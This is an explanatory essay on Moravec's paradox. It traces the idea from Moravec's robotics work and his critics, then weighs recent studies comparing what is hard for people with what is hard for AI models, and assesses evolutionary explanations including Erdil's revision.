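# Moravec's paradox and the gap between passing tests and surviving in open-ended environments

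## What Moravec observed and where the idea came from

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers tend to do well at what people find difficult, such as calculation, board games and test questions, and badly at what people do without effort, such as recognising a cup or walking across a room. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who described the pattern in the 1970s and 1980s. The best-known explanation is Moravec's own, that evolution has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than reasoning. Another is that a board game has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a kitchen or a street keeps producing situations that nobody listed in advance. If so, a machine could pass very demanding tests and still cope badly on its own in the world.

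In the sentence people usually quote, from his book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec (1988) wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult-level performance" at checkers or on the problems in intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He was comparing how much work it takes to build each kind of machine, and he set a much higher standard for checkers and tests than for perception and mobility.

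He was also answering an old criticism of roboticists. In the surrounding passage, which *On logic and generative AI* (2024) reprints, Moravec recalled that some builders of successful reasoning programs in the early 1970s blamed the poor results in robotics on the abilities of the people who chose the field. He called this snobbery and compared it to how theoretical physicists sometimes regard experimentalists. He thought the growing number of demonstrations had shown that the roboticists had the harder job.

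### Shakey and the blocks

Shakey is the robot that best shows what Moravec meant. Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute in California developed it between about 1966 and 1972. Its most impressive task was to push a block off a platform that it could not climb without help. *Mobile Robots* (Moravec, 1984) describes both its planning system and its vision system.

A program called STRIPS did the planning, using statements about the room such as "the block is on the platform" or "the ramp is by the wall". For each action the robot could take, the programmers had specified the conditions it required and the changes it would cause. Suppose the goal is a block on the floor. Pushing the block off the platform would achieve it, but the robot must first be on the platform. To get there it needs a ramp against the platform's edge, and to put the ramp there it must first go to the ramp. STRIPS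 treats each unmet condition as a new goal until it reaches an action the robot can take immediately. Reversing this chain gives the plan: go to the ramp, push it to the platform, drive up, and push the block off. If something went wrong along the way, STRIPS could patch the plan. Although Moravec was critical of this school of research, in 1984 he called the program powerful and unmatched.

All this is symbol manipulation, and it takes little computation because a short list of statements contains everything that matters to the problem. Producing those statements from a camera image is harder. The camera gives the computer an array of numbers, about a million for a good picture, each recording the brightness or colour of one point. The array doesn't mark where the block stops and the wall begins. Shakey's designers made the job as easy as possible by furnishing its rooms with clean walls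 and a few large, smooth objects. Even so, the vision program took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene, and the robot performed its best task only in separate parts. Moravec described similar difficulties with the robot arms of the mid-1960s, which handled bright cubical blocks on a dark tabletop. Their builders had faster computers and longer programs than the people who had already automated chess, geometry and calculus problems, but the arms only sometimes managed, with luck, to find and grasp a block.

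The hour Shakey took is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the delay reflects neglect. Shakey's designers cared about logic and left vision and motor control mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates, and the vision code was inefficient. Another reason for caution is that Moravec had worked on a competing robot, the Stanford Cart. The Cart is better evidence because its builders put perception first from the beginning. It moved a metre at a time and computed for about 15 minutes before each move, so crossing a large room took about five hours, as long as its batteries lasted. In a later essay, *The Universal Robot*, Moravec wrote that the period's reasoning programs performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs needed hours to pick up a few blocks and often failed altogether.

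### The argument about computing power

Moravec first attributed the problem to slow computers. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), written at Stanford, he estimated how far the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, fell short of human vision. He considered simple image operations, such as subtracting the local average brightness from every point. From the anatomy of the eye and brain, he estimated that human vision performs the equivalent of 10,000 such operations a second, each on a million points. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure to 100,000 because, he reasoned, a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of the image. He also estimated that the whole brain was about a million times more powerful than the PDP-10, based on 40 billion neurons that could each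 change state a thousand times a second.

Moravec stated the contrast between easy and hard tasks outright in a less technical version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). He listed the successes of the day: a checkers program that occasionally beat champions, a chess program that won the Minnesota Open in March 1977, and a system from MIT that did symbolic algebra and calculus better, in many ways, than most people with experience in those fields. He wrote that the most disappointing results came in the things "that humans do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning". Because he counted common sense reasoning among the hard tasks, his contrast was not simply between thinking and sensing.

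*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objected to the argument from computing power within the month. It survives in a Stanford archive under the initials of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who very probably wrote it. The critic doubted that the ideas of the time would yield human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power, and he used Moravec's own figures to argue against him. If the eye takes in ten images a second and performs 10,000 operations a second, then each image needs 1,000 operations. A PDP-10 would take 160 seconds for each operation, so one image would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed were all that was missing, he should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw properly but took about two days per image.

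This is a good objection, and Moravec had only a partial answer. He explained in the 1978 version that his programs needed several minutes for each image, and that he could often judge a change to a program only after tens of images, which meant hours of waiting. He could not try many promising ideas because they would have slowed the program another ten or a hundred times. He was plausibly right that slow machines also slow down the search for the right program, but in saying so he conceded that somebody still has to find it.

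By 1984 Moravec was presenting this as an apparent contradiction. An average computer could add a million large numbers in a second, more than a million times faster than a person, yet the same sort of computer took an hour to steer a robot across a large room. He again estimated that computers fell short of what vision required by a factor of 100,000. He miscalculated by converting 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. Correcting this raises the factor to about 1.2 million. Estimates of this kind are accurate only to within an order of magnitude or two.

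### Minsky, Brooks and Pinker

Others noticed the same contrast. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky of MIT asked why researchers had misjudged which tasks would be hard. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," he wrote. We barely notice a mental process that works smoothly, whereas a clumsy one, such as long division, forces us to attend to every step. People therefore have some idea of how they do long division but almost none of how they recognise a face. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Minsky's shorter version, "easy things are hard".

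Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, thought the field had defined intelligence wrongly. Early researchers, he later wrote, had in effect defined it as "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, theorems and algebra problems. They did not count telling a coffee cup from a chair, since a four-year-old can do it. In the 1980s he therefore set out to build robots that sensed and acted without any reasoning.

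The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the idea to general readers in *The Language Instinct* (1994). He wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He predicted that stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members would be in danger of losing their jobs to machines, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades.

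### Newell's "myth"

The idea is older than any of these statements and older than its name, which was in use by December 2010 at the latest, when it appeared in the title of *To study the phenomenon of the Moravec's Paradox* (2010). Allen Newell had already written about the belief as history in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1982), and he had a low opinion of it. Newell had helped write some of the first reasoning programs, and he warned readers that he was a partisan in parts of the story.

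Newell traced the belief to a division of labour between about 1955 and 1965. One group of researchers described intelligent systems with continuous quantities, as engineers and physicists do, and worked on recognising printed characters, speech and visual patterns. The other group, which became the AI community, described them with symbols and programs, and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. Its members considered recognition tasks intellectually trivial beside their own. "Just because of that", Newell wrote, "a myth grew up" that the higher reasoning functions are fairly easy to automate and the functions people share with other animals are very hard. On this view, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was an addition to it. The two groups gradually moved into separate university departments, and in 1971 the main international AI conference resolved to stop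 accepting papers on pure pattern recognition.

Newell used the word "myth" without offering evidence in that passage that recognition had turned out to be easy. His dates matter more, because if they are right, people were already ranking the two kinds of task before Shakey existed, and the ranking cannot have originated in the robot failures of the 1970s. His account also complicates the comparison, because two communities with different methods, training and ideas of what was worth doing had each reported on their own half of it.

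### Four claims under one name

Writers use the name for at least four claims, which need different evidence:

- The computation claim: reasoning takes less computation than perception. This was Moravec's position in 1976, and he expressed it in operations per second.
- The programming claim: reasoning is easier to program than perception. The 1988 sentence, with its talk of what is easy or difficult to make computers do, is a claim of this kind.
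- The inverse-relation claim: across tasks in general, the harder a task is for people, the easier it tends to be for machines, and the reverse. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* supports it with complex mathematics, chess, Go and translation among hundreds of languages, all of them very hard for people and relatively easy for machines.
- The forecasting claim: what people find hard today is a guide to what machines will take over next. Pinker's list of endangered professions depends on it.

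The computation claim can be true of a task when the programming claim is not, and vice versa. Trying every possible key to a cipher takes an enormous amount of computing but only a few lines of code. A program that applies a country's tax law needs very little computing, but somebody has to write thousands of rules correctly. McCarthy's 1976 objection, if it was his, rests on this difference. He could accept that vision requires a great many operations and still deny that more operations would produce it.

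The inverse-relation claim is the paradox itself, and it goes well beyond the handful of tasks Moravec reported from either end of the scale. Showing a relation across tasks in general requires a fair sample, including tasks that are hard for both people and machines and tasks that are easy for both; the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox merely reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. For the forecasting claim to be true, the relation would also have to hold for tasks that nobody has yet tried to automate, and employers would have to find the replacement worth its price. *To study the phenomenon of the Moravec's Paradox* made this kind of claim in 2010, using the paradox to explain why machines were replacing engineers but not artists and musicians.

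### The vocabulary of learning machines

Shakey's designers wrote its rules by hand, but most current systems learn theirs through training, and people now debate the paradox in machine learning terms.

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it observes and acts upon. For a program that plays checkers, the environment consists of the board, the rules and the opponent. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each possible action. A reward function assigns a number to what a learning system does, and training adjusts the system to increase that number. In checkers the number might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

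Reinforcement learning uses such numbers to train an agent. The agent plays many games, the reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the choices that led to high scores become more likely. If r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on up to the last step T, the algorithm searches for a policy that makes the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T as large as possible on average. If a task has no last step, this sum could grow forever, so the usual solution is to multiply each later reward by a further factor slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The method doesn't supply the reward function, so somebody has to write it or find some other source for the number. For checkers, the reward function can be written in one line.

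The training distribution is the range of situations a system meets during training and how often each occurs. A system may do well within that range and poorly outside it. Although blocks-world vision was written by hand rather than trained, it had a similar problem. Its methods worked to some extent on smooth blocks against clean walls, but Moravec found them completely inappropriate for the ordinary rooms and outdoor scenes the Cart had to deal with.

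A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of scoring them, that researchers use to compare systems. An intelligence test becomes a benchmark when someone gives it to a machine, and a match against a checkers champion can also serve as one. Moravec didn't name a test or score for the other half of his comparison, what a one-year-old can do.

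## Whether tasks hard for people are easy for machines

To test whether tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa, a researcher would score a set of tasks on how hard each is for people and for machines, then check whether the two scores move in opposite directions. The answer depends on how the researcher chooses the tasks and measures their difficulty.

### Measures of difficulty

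The usual measures of how hard a task is for people are how long it takes, how often they fail, how much their performance varies, and how much training they need. Tasks are often hard by one measure and easy by another. Finding one fact in a huge pile of documents might take someone days, but it needs no special training and most people would eventually succeed. AI systems can search such texts quickly, an example from *Where is my ten minute AGI* by the research institute Epoch AI. Measured by time, the task is hard for people and easy for machines, which supports the paradox, but measured by training or failure rate it is easy for both, which counts against it.

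The time a task takes also depends on who does it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI testing organisation METR, found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it. Of 558 human attempts at the study's longer tasks, 286 succeeded, and the researchers averaged only the times of those. A task that nine in ten people fail and the tenth finishes in 20 minutes therefore counts as a 20-minute task. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) corrected for this on some benchmarks by dividing the time by the share of people who succeed, which would turn the 20 minutes into 200.

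*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), a study of American jobs, measures how hard a task is by how much people differ in their ability to do it. The idea is that evolution has brought everyone to a similar level at things like touch, so people differ little at easy tasks and a lot at hard ones. The measure fails for tasks that nobody can do. No one can read an undeciphered script, so people don't differ in their ability to read it, and the measure rates it as easy as feeling whether a surface is rough. The measure also assumes the evolutionary explanation, so it cannot be used to test that explanation independently.

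One can measure how hard a task is for machines by their success rate, the computation or data they use, or the engineering effort behind them. Moravec's 1988 sentence was about engineering effort. Recent studies nearly always use success rates, which are the easiest to collect but describe only the finished system. A competent programmer can write a perfect noughts-and-crosses player in an afternoon, whereas chess programs took decades to beat the best players. Today no person can expect to beat either, so the two games are equally easy for machines by success rate, even though chess took far more engineering effort.

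Difficulty also depends on what has to be done with the material. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026), which deals with language tasks, separates a text's inherent complexity from how much people disagree when they label it, and makes a similar division for language models. For example, readers may disagree about whether a short, plain sentence is sarcastic.

### Narayanan's objection

In January 2026 Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair set of tasks, because AI researchers discuss only the tasks they find interesting. These are tasks that people can do and machines can't yet, such as playing football, and tasks that machines do much better than people, such as searching the web. Researchers rarely discuss the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses, which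 programmers solve routinely. Serious researchers also mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or picking hit songs.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 400 tasks, divided equally:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people | 100 | 100 |

The correlation in such a table runs from −1, when every task is hard for one side and easy for the other, to 1, when every task is hard for both or easy for both. It equals the number of tasks hard for both times the number easy for both, minus the number hard only for people times the number hard only for machines, all divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Here the two products are equal, so the correlation is 0, and how hard a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is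 for machines.

Now suppose researchers overlook 90 of the tasks that are easy for both people and machines and 90 of those that are hard for both. Ten remain in each of these cells, and every row and column adds up to 110. The correlation becomes (10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110), or about −0.82, although nothing about the tasks has changed.

Selection of this kind could even turn a positive correlation negative. With 150 tasks that are easy for both people and machines, 150 that are hard for both, and 50 in each of the other two cells, the correlation is 0.5. If researchers again overlook nine-tenths of the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, it falls to about −0.54.

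The example shows what selection could do, which may differ from what it has done. Nobody knows how many tasks belong in each cell, and Narayanan doesn't try to count them. Some of his examples could go elsewhere in the table, since football takes years to play well and anyone who can read can search the web. But he is right that a list of memorable examples is very poor evidence for a general inverse relation. The examples do support the weaker claim that some things people find easy have been very hard for machines, because that only requires the examples to be true.

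The choice of benchmark tasks can make machines look worse or better than they are. Kwa and colleagues point out that designers often choose problems that current models fail, which makes machines look worse compared with people. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for machines than real work in the same field, because the tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy for developers to train on.

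### Narrow bands of human ability

The paradox could also appear without any inverse relation if the tasks people find easy and the tasks they find hard need similar amounts of computation. Almost no one can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, yet long multiplication needs only about a hundred single-digit products, each easy for a person, and some adding. A computer that performs a million steps a second finishes either a single product or the whole calculation almost instantly. Similarly, people recognise a cup on a bare table more easily than one half hidden in a dim kitchen, but a PDP-10 had far too little power for either task.

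In online discussions of the paradox, some people argue that human ability covers a narrow band on any one scale of computation, and that the machines of a given period usually lie entirely above or below it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the compatible point that playing chess far better than people is not computationally difficult, and that people in general are bad at the game.

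If this is right, the paradox would still appear whenever someone compared a sum with a picture, even if sums ranked in the same order of difficulty for people and machines, and so did pictures. The contrast would also change as machines passed through the range of human ability on one kind of task after another. Something like this happened with object recognition, once a standard example of the paradox. Narayanan notes that people stopped citing it after performance jumped in 2012 and 2013.

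### Human time and machine success

Kwa and colleagues compared how long tasks take people with how often AI agents complete them, mainly in software work. Their 170 tasks include picking out a particular type of file from a list, which takes a professional three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes eight hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and ran each agent about eight times per task. The longer a task took people, the less often the agents succeeded, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success.

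The study uses this formula for an agent's chance of success:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes people, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the logistic function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, h was about 110 minutes. METR later estimated the average slope at roughly 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so each doubling of the time a task takes people multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, the formula gives o3 about a 65% chance of completing a 55-minute task and a 35% chance of completing a 220-minute one.

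In this field, tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines, the opposite of what Moravec's paradox predicts. But the study provides little evidence about the contrast between reasoning and perception, because nearly all its tasks come from one kind of work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to vary greatly across domains.

METR's 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks found such variation. Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were between 50 and 200 minutes or more, while those for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Agents therefore had about as much trouble with a mouse-and-keyboard task of a minute or two as with a programming task of an hour or two. Poor tools may explain part of the gap, because OSWorld, which introduced one of the screen benchmarks, attributed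 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Still, people click buttons without thinking. The narrow-band argument also predicts this pattern of similar horizons within a field and a large gap between fields.

The time people need for a task is not always a good guide to whether a machine can do it, and some substitutes are worse. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A person with a video player can skip to the relevant part, so a video's length is a poor measure of how hard the question is. Similarly, the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

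### Short office tasks that agents fail

Agents have since become much better at the short screen tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld. The original tasks typically take a person about two minutes, while the paper introduces 108 longer ones with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. One requires the agent to file an expense claim using receipts in an inbox, charges in a bank account and personal details from an earlier claim. Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person. The paper compares these estimates with the average score of five AI models, counting partial credit. It classes a task as hard for agents if the average is below 0.3 and easy if it is above 0.7.

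The agents had more trouble with tasks that take people longer. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, compared with 57.4% of those that take 30 minutes to two hours and 44.4% of those under 30 minutes. But only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for the agents. The researchers attribute this to demands that people hardly notice. In one task, an advertisement drifts around the screen. A person just closes it, but the agent works from still screenshots, and the advertisement has moved by the time the agent clicks. The researchers conclude that time horizons measured on software tasks carry over only partly to general computer use.

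The 11.1% is probably one task out of nine, since the paper's percentages fit a division of 108 tasks into 9 short, 61 medium and 38 long. Few tasks of any length could have met the standard for "easy", an average above 70%, because the five models whose results the paper breaks down averaged about 37% across the whole benchmark, and two of them only about 22%. The designers also set out to include things that trouble agents, such as moving windows and instructions that change halfway through, and had little reason to include tasks that are easy for both people and agents.

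Agents still do worse on tasks that take people longer when only fully completed tasks are counted, which avoids the arbitrary cut-offs. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the 25 tasks estimated to take people under 45 minutes and none of the 17 longest. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% and none. The agents therefore do fail most of the short tasks, but tasks that are harder for people also tend to be harder for the agents.

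### Addition and counting zeros

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, came to the subject from experimental economics, where researchers pay people to do tedious tasks in order to measure effort. Online participants can now pass such work to an AI model. To find out how well that would go, the economists gave screenshots of eight standard tasks to 23 models, 20 times each:

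| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Finding the two numbers in a grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding a string with a table of letters and digits | 94.1% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Copying distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of symbols and spaces | 37.0% |
| Counting the zeros in a grid of 150 digits | 27.2% |
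| Completing a six-by-six Sudoku | 25.0% |

Addition and counting zeros seem to show Moravec's contrast on a small scale. Belotti and colleagues conclude that tasks their field considers mentally demanding, such as addition, are the most exposed to automation, while less demanding visual searches are harder to automate. However, they tested no people, so their ranking of human difficulty relies on the field's opinion. Sudoku also fits their conclusion poorly, because the models did worst on it and it is plausibly the hardest of the eight tasks for people too.

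The models also differed more than the averages show. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly in 85% of its attempts, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus. The best model for each task scored at least 75%, so using only those scores would remove most of the contrast. The economists also marked an answer wrong if the model took longer than 120 seconds or used more than 2,048 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), including those used for reasoning. These limits may have lowered the Sudoku scores most. A one-line program could count the zeros without error if the grid were provided as text, so the difficulty is specific to language models counting items in a picture and doesn't apply to computers in general.

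### Correlations in other tests

Several recent studies have measured the correlation between how well people and machines do on the same tasks, and it is usually positive. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language, taken from tests of how well software represents the meaning of texts. The correlation between their scores was 0.52, where 1 would mean that the tasks had the same order of difficulty for people and models. For individual models it ranged from 0.30 to 0.57. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 19 data points.

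A word puzzle from the *New York Times* gives a much better measure of human difficulty, because about 10,000 people attempt each one. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between how hard people found the answers and how often models missed them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models matched human difficulty more closely than the openly available Qwen models, and size made almost no difference among most of the Qwen models.

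*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children on six tasks. Tasks that were easier for children tended to be easier for the models too, though the models were unusually good at vocabulary and very poor at mental rotation (imagining how an object would look if turned). Within each task, what was hard for children only weakly matched what was hard for the models. Children were relatively better at addition and worse at fractions, and they rotated flat shapes more easily than solid ones, whereas the models did better with solid shapes.

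*CogToM* (2026), a test of how well models understand other people's thoughts and perceptions, is the only one of these studies to claim the paradox as its own finding. On most of its tasks, the models' accuracy roughly matched how often two human experts gave the same answer. On some tasks, however, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, while the models averaged between 30% and 80% accuracy. These few exceptions to a positive trend do not show that tasks easier for people are generally harder for models. Agreement between experts is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since ambiguous questions can cause disagreement too.

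The widest gap comes from *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of 85 visual puzzles. In one kind, the test-taker counts the loops in a tangle. Three people got all of these right, while six leading models got them all wrong. Over the whole test, the people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. So in July 2026 some visual tasks were still easy for people and very hard for the leading models. The test can't show whether tasks that are hard for people are easy for models, because the people found almost everything in it easy.

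### A broader sample of work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, come closest to sampling tasks without regard to what AI researchers find interesting. They selected tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, and wrote two concrete examples of each. More than 40 language models attempted the work, five on each example. People with experience of the job then estimated how long each example would take a person and rated the models' work from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

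In the first version of the study, making a task ten times longer lowered the chance of acceptable work from 60% to about 52%. At METR's average slope, the same increase would lower it from 60% to about 17%. The models did significantly worse on longer tasks in roughly a quarter of job families, and the researchers detected no relation between length and performance in the rest. A revision in July 2026 extended the study to more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 ratings. According to Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, an article for the MIT Sloan business school, making a task ten times longer lowered the chance by six or seven percentage points in the revised study.

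For ordinary written work, then, how long a task takes people is a very weak guide to whether a model can do it. The results look much more like the imaginary table with 100 tasks in every cell than like an inverse relation. But the sample leaves out most of what Moravec was talking about. The researchers used GPT-4 to screen the catalogue and kept only tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, which removed purely physical work. The screening also removed desk tasks that GPT-4 judged unsuitable for language models, so it selected partly on what the study was meant to measure. The models also received all the information they needed, which often takes a worker some effort to find.

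### What the data can decide

These studies mainly test the claim that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines, and they count against it for tasks that can be presented on a screen. Where researchers have compared tasks across a range of difficulty, those harder for people are usually harder for machines too, though the relationship varies from strong in software to almost nonexistent across written work in general. Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines differ most when comparing different kinds of task, especially when a task requires close attention to an image or quick reactions to a changing screen. This is a good reason not to assume that a system that can do difficult tasks can also do easy ones, but it isn't a reason to expect the system to fail at them.

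The studies provide much less evidence about the computation and programming claims. They test finished models, and a success rate does not show the minimum computation a task requires or how much work went into making the model capable of it. Belotti and colleagues record what each model cost to run, but this does not establish the minimum either, because a language model uses far more computation to add three numbers than addition needs.

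Testing the forecasting claim requires data over time, and Kwa and colleagues have some for software, where GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was two seconds and o3's in 2025 was 110 minutes. Models could do software tasks that are quick for people before they could do longer ones, so someone who had expected machines to start with what people find hard would have got the order wrong. These data don't settle whether machines will be able to do desk work as a whole before cooking or gardening.

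A fair test would start from a list of tasks compiled without AI in mind, such as one drawn from diaries of how people spend their days, without dropping the physical ones. It would include tasks that everyone finds trivial and tasks that nobody can do. The researchers would decide in advance how to measure difficulty for people and which people to ask, and would try several measures to see whether the answer changed. They would specify the AI system, its budget and the form in which it receives the task, and repeat the test as systems improved. They would also report how difficulty for people relates to difficulty for machines within each kind of task, separately from how the two relate across kinds.

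Even then, someone would have to decide what counts as one task. Opening a door could be a single entry or a separate one for every type of handle, and arithmetic could be divided into any number of entries. Whoever draws up the list can change the correlation by dividing some activities more finely than others. Weighting each activity by the hours people spend on it would at least make the choice explicit, but the result would depend on how people currently spend their time, and a different weighting could give a different answer.

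## The evolutionary explanation

Although difficulty for people and difficulty for machines may not be inversely related in general, some things that people find easy have been very hard for machines. Moravec explained this by evolution. In a passage of *Mind Children* quoted in *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019), he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience" of the world and how to survive in it. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and concluded that it isn't especially difficult in itself but seems so because people are bad at it.

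Moravec argued in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that selection favours intelligence in animals that move about, because they keep meeting unfamiliar situations and a wrong move can take them over a cliff. His best evidence was the octopus, whose ancestors separated from ours about a billion years ago by his dating, before either had eyes or a brain. Octopuses and squid now have big brains and excellent eyes, while most of their shellfish relatives stay in one place and have neither. He added that the few neural circuits anyone had mapped, such as the flight controller of the locust and the early stages of vertebrate vision, were efficient and clever. But those circuits all serve old skills, so they can't show that the circuits for newer skills are any worse.

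Moravec used the calculation of π in *The Universal Robot* to show how badly people do at newer skills. The longest calculation by hand, from 1873, took William Shanks several years and reached 707 digits, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was about equal to a person in narrow reasoning such as chess, but a million times worse at perception and movement.

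The argument has three premises:

- The longer a skill has been evolving, the better natural selection has optimised the parts of the brain behind it.
- People find highly optimised skills effortless.
- The better optimised a skill is, the harder it is to build a machine that matches people at it.

If these claims are true, skills that evolved long ago will feel easy to us but be hard to reproduce in machines. Skills that take us effort may be simple for a machine, but some may also be inherently hard.

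### Age, effort and difficulty

A long evolutionary history doesn't always make a skill hard to reproduce. Mammals have regulated their body temperature for well over 100 million years, and they die if they fail, yet a thermostat does much the same job with a handful of parts. Animals could sense light long before they could recognise objects, but a short program can measure the brightness of a picture. Some problems have simple solutions, and once one has evolved, further selection does little to improve it.

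The age of a skill also depends on how one describes it. Reading is about 5,000 years old, but it uses a much older ability to tell shapes apart. Someone defending the evolutionary explanation could call reading new if machines do it well and old if they do it badly.

How effortless a skill feels is an unreliable sign of its evolutionary age, because practice also makes skills effortless. Fluent readers can hardly look at a word without reading it, although natural selection has had almost no time to act on reading. Moravec added in 1991 that people underrate seeing and moving because every human being and most animals can do them. That reason concerns how common a skill is, which is separate from effort, since an experienced interpreter may find interpreting easy even though few people can do it.

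Optimised skills are plausibly harder to match when the target is human performance. People see extremely well but, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* points out, are bad at chess, so a machine must improve much more to equal them at seeing. Still, a low human standard doesn't make reasoning itself easy. Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that symbolic programs of the kind Moravec praised, such as STRIPS, reasoned well only in narrow settings with complete rules and soon went wrong on real-world problems.

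The argument works best for arithmetic. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) compared calculation to little ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which people can produce only by concentrating hard enough to calm the water. A machine built for arithmetic has no turbulence to calm. People find long sums hard because the brain is poorly suited to them, so human effort is a bad measure of the problem's difficulty. The same may not be true of proving theorems or running a company.

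### Erdil's revision

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought Moravec's explanation captured something important but was inadequate as it stood. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, starts by estimating how much computation a person's learning takes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average. Erdil counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the total is:

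10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

By his account, the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation as this, and far more data than a person takes in. If they also learned as efficiently as the brain, they would be superhuman. They weren't, so he infers that the brain has better algorithms for at least some tasks. The brain's algorithms aren't better for every task, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about the text.

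This inference assumes that each synapse firing counts as one operation. The estimate's hundredfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about how often synapses fire. If each firing is equivalent to many operations, the brain may have more computing power than the machines, and there would be less reason to think its algorithms are better.

Erdil then considers how evolution could have passed those algorithms on. Storing the strengths of 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times less. (Three billion base pairs at two bits each would be 750 megabytes, but the argument holds with either figure.) The genome therefore cannot list the brain's connection strengths as a file lists a trained network's weights. It has room for the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts,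 and each person has to learn the rest. On this view, Moravec's billion years of experience improved the way people learn from their own experience, but could not have been stored in the brain as learned content.

Erdil adds a second condition to age, proposing that the brain will have highly optimised machinery for a skill if the skill is old and being better at it has strongly increased fitness (an animal's expected contribution to later generations). Age matters because selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria exposed to the drug in a laboratory, can take hundreds of generations to become common. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while the reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the first.

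He admits that his explanation has a gap, because the extra time made no difference if evolution found the best possible design early. He takes the poor performance of AI systems on some tasks as a reason, though not a decisive one, to think there was room for improvement. But that poor performance is what the theory is supposed to explain, so it isn't independent evidence.

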